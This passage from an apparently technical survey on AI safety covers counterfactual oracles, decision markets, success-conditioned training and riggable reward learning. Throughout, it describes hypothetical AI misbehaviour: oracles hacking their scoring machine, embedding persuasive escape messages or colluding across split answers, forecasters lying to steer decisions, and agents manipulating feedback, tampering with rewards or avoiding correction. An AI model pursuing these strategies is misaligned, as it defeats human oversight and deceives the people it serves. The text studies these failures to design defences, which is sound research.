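This can happen even if nobody breaks the rule about second questions. Rival firms might each build a counterfactual oracle for the same market, and their oracles would learn from each other unless the firms agreed to share their random draws. If a forecast of bankruptcy is enough to cause one, two oracles could both keep predicting bankruptcy, and each would be correct because of the other's forecast. The designers have chosen the wrong event, and replacing conditioning with intervention wouldn't help, since the first oracle's erasure is random and E(F | do(E₁)) is also about 10.4. Oracles that share a way of reasoning might even reach bargains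 without communicating, depending on how they treat their own choices.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Erasures need to be rare because each one withholds an answer that somebody wanted, but the oracle learns only from erasures. If ε is 0.001, getting a thousand scored answers takes about a million questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest getting more from each erasure by asking many questions at once and adding up their scores.

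Holtman's version has no real erasures. The oracle plans using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, while real people always see the answer. Its records therefore contain no examples of how people respond to a blank screen. Holtman regards real erasures as a kind of exploration that would supply the missing data. He also suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which gave them no more information about the present question than a blank screen would.

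Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains erasure more simply, as the oracle training on the current episode. In ordinary supervised learning, too, the system's answers don't affect the correct answers it learns from, since people usually collect those before deploying it. But the data go out of date as the world changes. A counterfactual oracle keeps learning while in use, from a random sample of the questions people ask it.

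The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the same arrangement for human supervision in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The random choice comes after the system has answered. If the system can't predict that choice, it can't distinguish training cases from those in which people use its answers, so good behaviour in training should carry over. Christiano thought that less demanding methods would usually be enough, and that researchers would probably never need cryptographic-quality random numbers.

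A very capable oracle, however, must not be able to predict whether people will read its answer. If it knew they would, it would also know that its reward was 0 whatever it wrote. It would have no incentive to be accurate, although it would also have none to manipulate them.

### Tampering and the end of the episode

Wei Dai considered it wrong or misleading to call the design safe because several problems remain, including the security of the scoring system. Dai at first argued that the oracle couldn't exploit a system that only measured the distance between the answer and the true value. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that the score still comes from a physical machine, and that making the machine hard to hack is the same sort of task as building a secure box. An erasure blocks the causal path through human readers, but not a path through the computer that holds the answer.

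Christiano answered that standard training wouldn't reward a network for hacking the machine, so the issue is what goal the network ends up with. Dai then pointed out that even an oracle that cared about the real distance between its answer and F, rather than the machine's output, could reduce that distance by breaking out and changing F. The designers need an oracle that behaves as though it had no influence on F even when it does, and Dai doubted that training would easily produce such an unnatural agent. Erasure also doesn't help if the oracle expects a hostile government or another AI to take control of its training signal, because it may then give answers that serve the new controller.

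The design also fails if the oracle cares about rewards in later episodes. It could answer every question with the same persuasive message, accept a poor score after each erasure, and wait for somebody to read the message and release the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the current episode. They can define the reward that way, but training might still produce an oracle with longer-term aims. Dai argued that adjusting a network after each episode to reduce that episode's error should push it away from sacrificing accuracy now for gains later. Others in the discussion were less sure, because a method that keeps whichever networks do best over many episodes could favour long-term aims directly, and training might more easily find an agent that ignores the boundaries between episodes.

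Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a short list of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", none of which is likely to get it released. There are no erasures, so people always read the answer, and it can still be self-fulfilling. The best questions are those whose best answer stays the same once it is announced. The reward must again end with the episode, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Two oracles could do the same together. Even if messages of up to 5 bits are safe, two oracles that each give half of a 10-bit answer can collude on a message that releases them both, if people can't check the first half before they receive the second.

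### Revivals in 2025 and 2026

Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, who founded the AI safety organisation LawZero, have taken up the idea for their Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the system only questions that assume its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes the output. The paper warns that the conditional probability may be undefined if this assumption contradicts the training data. If every answer in the data had readers, a deleted answer has probability zero, and the formula divides by zero, as the 2015 shutdown formula did in Holtman's car factory. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by actually erasing some answers.

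By March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) had proposed a different question, which is how probable an event would be if the system output a particular number q. The question is repeated for different values of q. For the company, the forecasts would be 4.2 + 0.6q, which gives people both the effect of the answer and the profit without one. Their paper, *The Scientist AI*, describes evaluating such counterfactuals accurately as an open problem.

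*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention. Conditioning on the prediction could mislead the system. If it normally gives a business a 90% chance of success only after seeing strong evidence, then conditioning on having said "90%" would raise its estimate of success, even if nobody heard the prediction. Intervening on the output removes this inference, so a hypothetical prediction can change the system's estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. The system trains on a fixed set of past records, and its training must not reward it for the consequences of its predictions. People can use later records of those consequences only as data for a new training run.

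This design can answer questions about the real world, including the effect of its own answers, without withholding any answers. But it depends on a learned causal model, where Armstrong and O'Rourke relied on a random device. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on small, deliberately created cases in which predictions affect outcomes. They leave open whether their safety argument holds when several such systems interact, a case that was also a problem for the counterfactual oracle.

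A prediction that takes its own release into account should still be correct after it is released, like the forecast of 10.5, but there may be several such predictions or none. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when any of the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would become correct if announced. A system free to pick among them could influence whether her business succeeds without being wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of prediction to a separate program that follows written rules that can be audited.

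Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values fixed in advance by a mathematical rule, which selects the smallest set that remains correct whichever part of it readers act on. If the answer must be an interval, and people respond smoothly and in the same direction as the forecast, the interval runs from the outcome if the oracle gives no answer to the self-confirming value that repeated corrections would reach from there. For the company, the interval is 6 to 10.5. The rule has a weakness in the start-up case. The start-up's chance of success is 0.4 with no answer, and corrections from there lead down to 0.1, so the smallest set leaves out both 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that must include every self-confirming value gives a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to tell the founder much.

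## Using a predictive model to choose actions

People often want predictions to help them decide what to do. They can ask what would follow a particular action, which gives P(outcome | action), or which action usually precedes a good outcome, which gives P(action | outcome). The counterfactual oracle's random erasures help little with either question, because nobody can score the answer until somebody acts.

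### When the decision maker knows more than the forecaster

Suppose a company's board is deciding whether to replace the chief executive, and a replacement would add 10 to the share price whatever condition the company is in. Half of all companies in this position are healthy and half are in trouble, and only their boards know which. Boards replace the chief executive in 90% of the troubled companies and 10% of the healthy ones.

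| | Keep | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Share price of a healthy company | 100 | 110 |
| Share price of a troubled company | 40 | 50 |
| Average, conditioning on the decision | 94 | 56 |
| Average, intervening on the decision | 70 | 80 |

90% of the companies that keep their chief executive are healthy, so their average price is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. A forecaster with perfect records but no access to the board's discussions will report 94 for keeping and 56 for replacing. Both figures are correct, since a decision to replace is strong evidence of trouble. But a board that decides by comparing them will keep a chief executive it should have replaced.

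*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, makes this objection to *decision markets*, in which people bet on the outcome of each possible action and the organisers refund bets on the actions not taken. "Futarchy" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for governing by such markets. The private information can be about motives as well as facts. If a board's chair fires the chief executive out of hatred, the chair may also harm the company in other ways, so the price given a firing can fall even if the firing itself would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015, and *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes these markets as a form of evidential decision theory.

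Dynomight argues that letting the prices make the decision does not avoid the problem, using the example of a market on two coins. The organisers flip the coin with the higher price, and a contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. If traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is worth nearly $1 today, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip A instead, and everyone who bet on B will get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this market with real traders and revealed the truth about B 24 hours before closing. By then, the traders had bid B far above A.

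Bailey's prices had corrected themselves by the close, but they might not if the closing time is a surprise. Suppose that each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that the truth about B comes out. The market closes first half the time, and the organisers then flip B if it has the higher price. Otherwise the truth comes out first, and they flip B only if it is the heads coin. If B has the higher price, they therefore flip it in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 79.5% of all cases, and it is flipped and lands heads in 59% of all cases. A contract on B is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. That is more than A's 60 cents, so when the market closes first, the organisers flip B, the worse coin.

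In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that both prices are badly biased. He considers the flaw minor because it arises only when information arrives after traders set the prices and before somebody decides. Organisers can counter it by letting insiders trade, announcing each decision just before they make it, or making some decisions at random. If they don't know when they will decide, they can run a separate market before each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. These methods make conditioning and intervention agree in the usual ways, by holding the common causes fixed or by randomising. *Decision Selection Bias*, another post on Hanson's blog, constructs a case in which a market wrongly favours keeping a chief executive, but reports that such errors are rare across the other correlations it tries.

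Dynomight proves that no payout formula can make traders bid what they believe if the organisers refund all bets whenever the price ends below some threshold. Two traders may agree about what would happen if the bet went ahead and disagree only about the cases that end in a refund. They will then bid the same amount, even though they disagree about how likely the event is.

### A forecaster with a reason to lie

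Suppose the decision maker has no private information and takes the action with the best forecast. Conditioning and intervening then give the same result, but a new difficulty arises because the forecasts determine which action the decision maker takes, and only the forecast for that action can be checked.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010, and Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, retells their example. Action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so a confident and correct forecast scores close to zero. This rule rewards honesty when a forecast has no influence. Here, honest reports lead to action 1 and an expected score of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If the forecaster reports 20% for action 1 and tells the truth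 about action 2, the decision maker takes action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The lie improves the score because action 2 has the more predictable result, and it carries no penalty because nobody finds out what action 1 would have led to. Othman and Sandholm proved that this can happen under any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, as long as the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Asking for P(outcome | do(action)) wouldn't help, because the forecaster in the example knows the effect of each action and misreports it.

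One possible solution is to let the forecaster choose the action and reward it in proportion to how good the result is. But then somebody has to specify what counts as good, and much of the appeal of using a forecaster was avoiding that task. A very capable forecaster scored only on accuracy would have a general reason to make the world more predictable, which could include killing people, since, as Hudson notes, people are most predictable when they are dead.

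*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes how the same incentive affects a trader. A manager will hire whichever of two developers has the higher market forecast of finishing on time. The forecasts are currently 60% for A and 80% for B, but the trader knows the true figures are 70% and 80%. Traders earn money by making the forecasts more accurate. This trader can improve only A's forecast, which pays nothing if the manager hires B. The trader can therefore gain by pushing B's forecast below 70% so that the manager hires A, the weaker candidate.

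Their repair is to give every action some chance. The decision maker looks at the forecasts, assigns each action a a probability d(a) greater than zero, and draws one at random. The forecaster's score for the action drawn is then divided by d(a). Write s(a) for the expected score of the forecast about action a if the decision maker takes it. The forecaster expects

Σ d(a) × s(a) / d(a) = Σ s(a),

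summed over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honesty is now worth −0.69 − 0.56 ≈ −1.26, and the lie about action 1 is worth −0.92 − 0.56 = −1.48.

The division can also correct for private information, if d(a) is the probability given everything the decision maker knows. Each healthy company that replaces its chief executive would then count nine times as much as each troubled one that does. The two groups would have equal total weight in the score, and the best forecast for replacing would be 80 instead of 56.

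Chen and colleagues also prove that no scheme can guarantee honest forecasts for every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. Two people who disagree only about an action that nobody will ever take expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring scheme can make them report differently. The decision maker must therefore sometimes take an action that looks terrible, and if its probability is one in a thousand, the score for it is multiplied by a thousand. As that probability approaches zero, the organisers' maximum possible payout grows without limit. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that a machine-learning system would need an enormous amount of data to learn from actions that are almost never taken.

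### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's alternative, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, uses at least two forecasters and pays each one only for beating the other. With two, the scores are

S₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂) and S₂ = s(p₂) − s(p₁),

where s is an ordinary scoring rule such as the logarithm, and p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken. For each action, the decision maker believes the more favourable of the two forecasts, and then takes the action that looks best.

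Each forecaster is now scored on how much more accurate it is than the other, so in the same example two honest forecasters both have an expected score of 0. If the first reports 20% for action 1 while the second truthfully reports 50%, the decision maker believes the 50% and takes action 1, and the first forecaster loses 0.22 to the second. If both report 20%, the decision maker takes action 2 and they tie, but either could have gained 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster that exaggerates by reporting 90% for action 2 gets the decision maker to take it, but then loses 1.19 to an honest rival. Steering people towards a predictable action no longer helps a forecaster, because it raises both forecasters' accuracy equally.

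Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its own report, the decision maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts of its outcome. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so a training process is unlikely to produce the right incentive by accident. Forecasts for the actions not taken may still be too low. To get honest forecasts for some of those too, the decision maker can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, without ever having to try a catastrophic one.

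In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with an incentive to influence the choice of action. A model without a competitor became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the simulated user's results stopped improving. When models competed under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed the manipulation from models that had already learned it, and did so faster than retraining them without the incentive, at least when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

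The proofs assume that the forecasters know the same things. If only one of them has studied action 2, it expects to win whenever the decision maker takes that action, so it may have a reason to oversell it, much like the trader who could improve only one developer's forecast. Slight differences between forecasts caused no dishonesty in the simulation, but they are a mild test. Competition also does not correct for the decision maker's private information, so two honest forecasters without access to the boardroom would both report 94 and 56.

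### Asking which action goes with success

A model can also choose actions without forecasting the result of each one. The Decision Transformer of 2021 learns from records of past behaviour, each labelled with its *return*, the total reward it earned. To use it, people specify a high return, and the model predicts what an agent that earned that return would do next. Researchers call this a *return-conditioned policy*. The approach appealed to them because it replaces the usual methods of reinforcement learning with ordinary prediction.

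Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give a gamble that defeats it. One action pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while the other always pays 10. Every record with a return of 100 contains the gamble, so

P(gamble | return = 100) = 1.

A model conditioned on a return of 100 will gamble every time and get 1 on average, when it could have gotten 10.

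A modest target isn't always safe either. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The first always returns 1, the second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never returns exactly 1. If the records contain all three equally often, a third of the records with a return of 1 come from the second action. A model asked for a return of 1 will therefore choose that action a third of the time and average −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17. More data would not change this, because the model's prediction is already correct.

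Conditioning on "return = 100" gives an action credit for luck, as in the example of the shutdown agent's mechanical arm. Here it does so by leaving out the 99% of gambles that lost. The user selected the lucky cases by setting the target, so the return-conditioned model isn't managing the news. An evidential decision theorist would choose the safe action, which is correct, since E(return | safe action) is 10 and E(return | gamble) is 1.

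The error lies in the direction of the conditioning, and intervention does not easily fix it. Intervening on the action gives 1 and 10 again, which is the right comparison, but making it requires the model to forecast the result of each action again. Intervening on the return is useless, because forcing the return to be 100 from outside gives no information about what the agent did. P(gamble | do(return = 100)) is therefore just the fraction of past agents who gambled.

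### Taking luck out of the target

Paster and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a target if and only if knowing that a past agent achieved it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to that agent's actions. A return of 100 fails this test because it reveals that the gamble paid off, while "took the safe action" passes.

The ESPER method first sorts the records into groups. One network assigns the groups while another is trained to predict the environment's next state, and the first network learns to make group membership useless for that prediction. ESPER then labels each record with its group's average return instead of its own. In the gamble, one group would have the label 1 and the other 10, so a model asked for 10 takes the sure prize. On a simple gambling task where the best possible average was 1, the Decision Transformer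 scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1. Against an unpredictable opponent at Connect Four, the Decision Transformer scored 0.8 and ESPER scored 0.99.

Yang and colleagues object that ESPER doesn't allow for random rewards, and that the model blends very different ways of behaving when they have the same average return. Their method replaces the return with a learned code for each record. The code may carry information about the agent's later actions, but none about later rewards or states beyond what the history and the current action already reveal. The method then uses a separate estimate of average return to choose the best code. Both ESPER and this method separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't, which is also the distinction behind uninfluenceable events. But their training must remove from the condition everything the agent cannot control, whereas the shutdown designs need a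 condition that the agent cannot control.

### Imitating success in 2025 and 2026

Conditioning on success is now a standard part of training language models. Developers let a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that succeed, and train the model to imitate them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that training on human preferences can also be seen as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes.

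The most precise account comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. If the old policy chooses action a with probability π(a), the new one chooses it with probability

π(a) × P(success | a) / P(success).

Russo proves that conditioning a policy on success never lowers its chance of success, even when outcomes depend partly on luck, provided that "success" means what the designers care about. However, the improvement can be small. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, a policy that chose them equally often will now choose the better one 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap in success rate between the original policy and the best one.

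The jackpot example doesn't contradict this, because it defined success as "a return of 100", which isn't the same as a high average. Russo describes a way to align the two by scaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labeling each record a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. The gamble then succeeds with probability 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the safe action with probability 0.1. A policy that initially chose them equally often will take the safe action 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 91% of the time after one round and about 99% after two.

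Developers often count any return above a threshold as a success. Russo tested thresholds on a problem with 99 volatile options that average 0.5 and one reliable option that averages 0.9. Moderately high thresholds worked better than the faithful conversion because they separated the reliable option more sharply from the others. Very high thresholds made the policy favour the volatile options and perform worse than before.

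The 2022 criticism still holds for ambitious targets in uncertain environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats it, saying that a high target selects actions with a good upper tail instead of a good average. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return in a game may also be luck, showing only that the opponent played badly. It adds that an earlier fix, which used worst-case returns, is accurate only when each move has a predictable result.

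Writing text is a favourable case because the environment adds no randomness as the text is written. When a language model chooses a word, the only immediate effect is to add that word to the text. Russo shows that imitating successful text then reproduces the path that led to success. This result doesn't extend to a model that trades shares or negotiates with people.

### Models that treat their own guesses as evidence

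A model that imitates experts can go wrong even without a target. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this problem *self-delusion*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In those records, whoever opens a box finds the prize:

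P(prize | opens box 1) = 1.

The model then has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random, as its data suggest, and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. Its real chance is

P(prize | do(opens box 1)) = 0.5.

The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was because the prize's location caused the choice. Nothing about the boxes caused the model's choice, so it isn't evidence about the prize. Treating it as evidence is the same kind of mistake as relying on a forecast based on the boards' decisions, where a hidden fact also influences both the action and the result.

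Repeated choices make the problem worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated a machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. The expert in the model's data pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the model pulls arm 3 at random and counts this as an expert's choice, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, which leaves them twice as high as before the pull.

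The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions and everything else as ordinary evidence. The next action then comes from

P(next action | do(past actions), past observations).

The pull itself no longer changes the odds, and a failure reduces them to a third. In three runs of 20 pulls each, the model that conditioned on its own actions settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated them as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

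The same delusion can occur in a language model. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that can't identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess becomes part of the text that the model continues. In most of its training data, writers who name an author know who the author is, so the model continues as though Maxwell wrote the paper.

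The remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden fact to say, during training, what it would have done at each point while the model acts on its own choices and sees their results. Ortega and colleagues describe learning this from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem, because once the model departs from what the recorded expert did, the recordings don't include what would have happened next. Conditioning and intervening differ less when the observations reveal the hidden fact, and they would give the same answer if the boxes were made of glass.

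Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to targets. When people tell a model to assume a good final result that depends partly on hidden facts, the model infers that those facts are favourable. A trading model asked for a profit will act as if it had the information that made past traders successful.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the hidden fact is the model's own skill. In their game, an agent plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among agents that play at random, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart, so P(diamond first | win) = 1/3. A model conditioned on winning therefore usually starts with a heart, as if a random player were going to choose the remaining cards. But the model itself would always follow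 an opening diamond with two more, so starting with a diamond would guarantee a win.

Retraining on the model's own games corrects this. The model starts with a diamond half the time after one round, two thirds of the time after two rounds, and four fifths after three. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining also eliminates self-delusion and leads to the best policy in the limit. They suggest this is one reason training language models on their own outputs makes them more effective. But the retraining needs real feedback. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers just add a model's text to its training data, the model will only confirm its own errors.

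### Predictors in place of agents

Some researchers hope to get useful work from very capable AI by building predictors instead of agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, considers using a powerful predictive model to generate plans for reducing the danger from advanced AI. People would describe a situation in which a good plan exists and ask the model to predict the plan's text. The researchers worry most that the model might predict what a malign AI would write instead of what a person would write, and that this risk grows as people ask more of the model.

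For some illustrative numbers, suppose that the model gives a 1% probability to a malign superintelligent AI being the author of the text. If people ask for a competent plan, which either kind of author would write half the time, the probability stays at 1%. If they ask for a brilliant plan, which a human author would write once in a thousand times and the AI half the time, it becomes

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.83.

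The calculation has the same form as the one for the jackpot. An unlikely success is evidence of an unusual cause, and here the cause may be dangerous. Intervening on the text to insert "a brilliant plan follows" would block the inference about its author, but it would also remove the reason to expect a brilliant plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore claims only that conditioning on something good can do much better than hoping for it, mainly while the model assigns a probability well under 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing.

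*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio's group, proposes a predictor without goals. One safeguard against the predictor steering its users is a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, so it can't improve its score by talking people out of an action. This removes the incentive that Othman and Sandholm identified, at least during training. Hudson cautions that a model trained only on historical data might still start to influence outcomes once it is in use and can detect that its predictions have effects.

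Even a predictor with no such tendency would use the boards' records to predict a share price of 56 if the chief executive is replaced, because that answers the question it was asked. The proposal's other safeguard, asking only about cases in which nobody reads the answer, would not help, because a board that replaces its chief executive without advice probably has a company in trouble. To get the useful answer, 80, people have to ask what would happen if something other than the board's private knowledge settled the decision, and the predictor needs a causal model to work that out.

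## Learning a reward from people the agent can influence

The shutdown designs assume that programmers have already written a goal for the agent, possibly a flawed one. Many designers would rather have the agent learn its goal from people's answers, ratings and corrections while it works. The agent then maximises whatever reward the later feedback reveals, and it can affect that feedback by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. A more capable agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers.

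### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which is right, and it will adopt whatever they answer. If it asks, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly divided and causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore asks, because asking has the higher expected value.

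Now suppose the agent knows its programmers well enough to be sure they will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause only one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer.

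This agent behaves this way even though it updates on its observations by Bayes' rule. Someone who expects tomorrow's news to make a storm look more likely should already think it more likely today, and by the same logic an agent that foresees the answer "cake" should already value cake. This agent doesn't, because its formula defines the right values as whatever the programmers say and leaves the question open if they say nothing. A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference*, an informal post about the problem, observed that such an agent treats people's words as the truth about values when they are only evidence of it.

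The same formula gives the agent a reason to learn and a reason to manipulate. Let p be the probability that the programmers will say "cake". An agent that is going to hear their answer expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p.

At p = 0.5, hearing the answer raises the agent's expectation from 1.5 to 2. Lowering p to 0.25 would raise the expectation by another 0.5. Utility indifference removes the agent's reason to manipulate, but also its reason to learn, because compensation cancels any gain from a change of goal.

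Armstrong considered requiring that no action change the expected probability that a given value is correct. This isn't strict enough. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easy, cake or death, or one of whichever is hard, and will learn which is easy before it acts. It expects the programmers to say that the hard one is right. Cake and death each keep an average probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, but asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent has a reason not to ask. The requirement must therefore hold given any fact, including which option is easy. Armstrong had no general method for building an agent that meets this stricter condition, and suspected that it might be too strict to be useful.

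### Choosing what is worse by every standard

Armstrong and colleagues later put the problem in a more general form. After a complete history h of actions and observations, a learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the first sum is over histories and the second over reward functions. The history enters twice, since it determines both how well the agent has done according to R and how much R counts. The process is riggable if the expected reward function depends on the policy.

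Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The reward function for becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and the one for becoming a doctor gives 1. The child will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks, and it knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Reward that counts |
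|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker: 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor: 1 |

The child asks the mother and scores 9 instead of 1, because its choice of parent determines which reward it is judged by. Yet asking the father is better according to both the banker reward and the doctor reward.

Suppose one policy is certain to do better than another under every candidate reward. An unriggable process never leads the agent to choose the worse one. For each reward, pick a number between the worst result of the better policy and the best result of the worse policy. If the process is unriggable, the expected reward function is the same under both policies, and so is the average of these numbers. The better policy must score above that average and the worse policy below it. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be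 reassigned, without changing the learning rule, so that the best-scoring policy is worse than another policy under all of them.

An unriggable process can still fail, as when the household robot tossed a coin, and the failure can even reverse the agent's goal. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The probability that the agent will be rewarded for a win by white is still 0.5, and the same is true for black, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

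They also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But that uninfluenceable process may use rewards that nobody intended. For example, if a child thinks all four combinations of parental answers are equally likely, the process can assign 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward to the world in which both parents would say "banker". The theorem guarantees that the agent acts as though it were learning facts, but not that those facts are about what people want.

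### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent must maximise the reward described in an envelope, and somebody will write the description in an hour. The agent can write it first. If the instruction instead refers to what somebody *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own description.

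In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the agent uses

P(R | h) = Σ P(μ | h) × P(R | do(default policy), μ),

where μ describes the facts that the agent cannot affect. As in the barometer counterfactual and the wristband robot's policy counterfactual, the agent infers those facts from what has actually happened, replaces its own actions with the default ones, and works out what people would then have told it.

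A small simulation compared this agent with the standard one. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each reward function half weight. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward.

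| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |
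| They always agree | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent doesn't ask, because half of the banker reward is worth more to it than the full doctor reward. When they might disagree, it asks the father because he is closer. The counterfactual agent avoids both errors, but the test favours it because the designers used the same parent to define the default policy and the correct answer.

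### Which path to cut

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to compare several remedies. In its example grid, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the reward function directly. The diagram has a path from the agent's action through its later reward function to its later reward. A standard agent exploits this path by making both rocks and diamonds valuable, and then collects both.

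One remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*. At time k, the agent evaluates every future state with the reward function Θ_k that it has at that moment, so it maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t).

This removes the link from later reward functions to the reward the agent is planning for. But another path remains if the agent foresees that its later choices will follow its later reward function. The agent then has a reason to preserve its present reward function, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The agent in the cake example would likewise avoid asking if it judged its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. It would value a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking would be worth 1 on average and staying ignorant 1.5.

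The designers can cut this second path by having the agent plan as though its present reward function will also govern its later choices. It then has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the grid, it doesn't detour around the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This works only if nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function, and Holtman's shutdown design has a similar requirement. The agent also plans badly for changes to its reward function, and may carry rocks to the goal area and later carry them out again. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two versions according to whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

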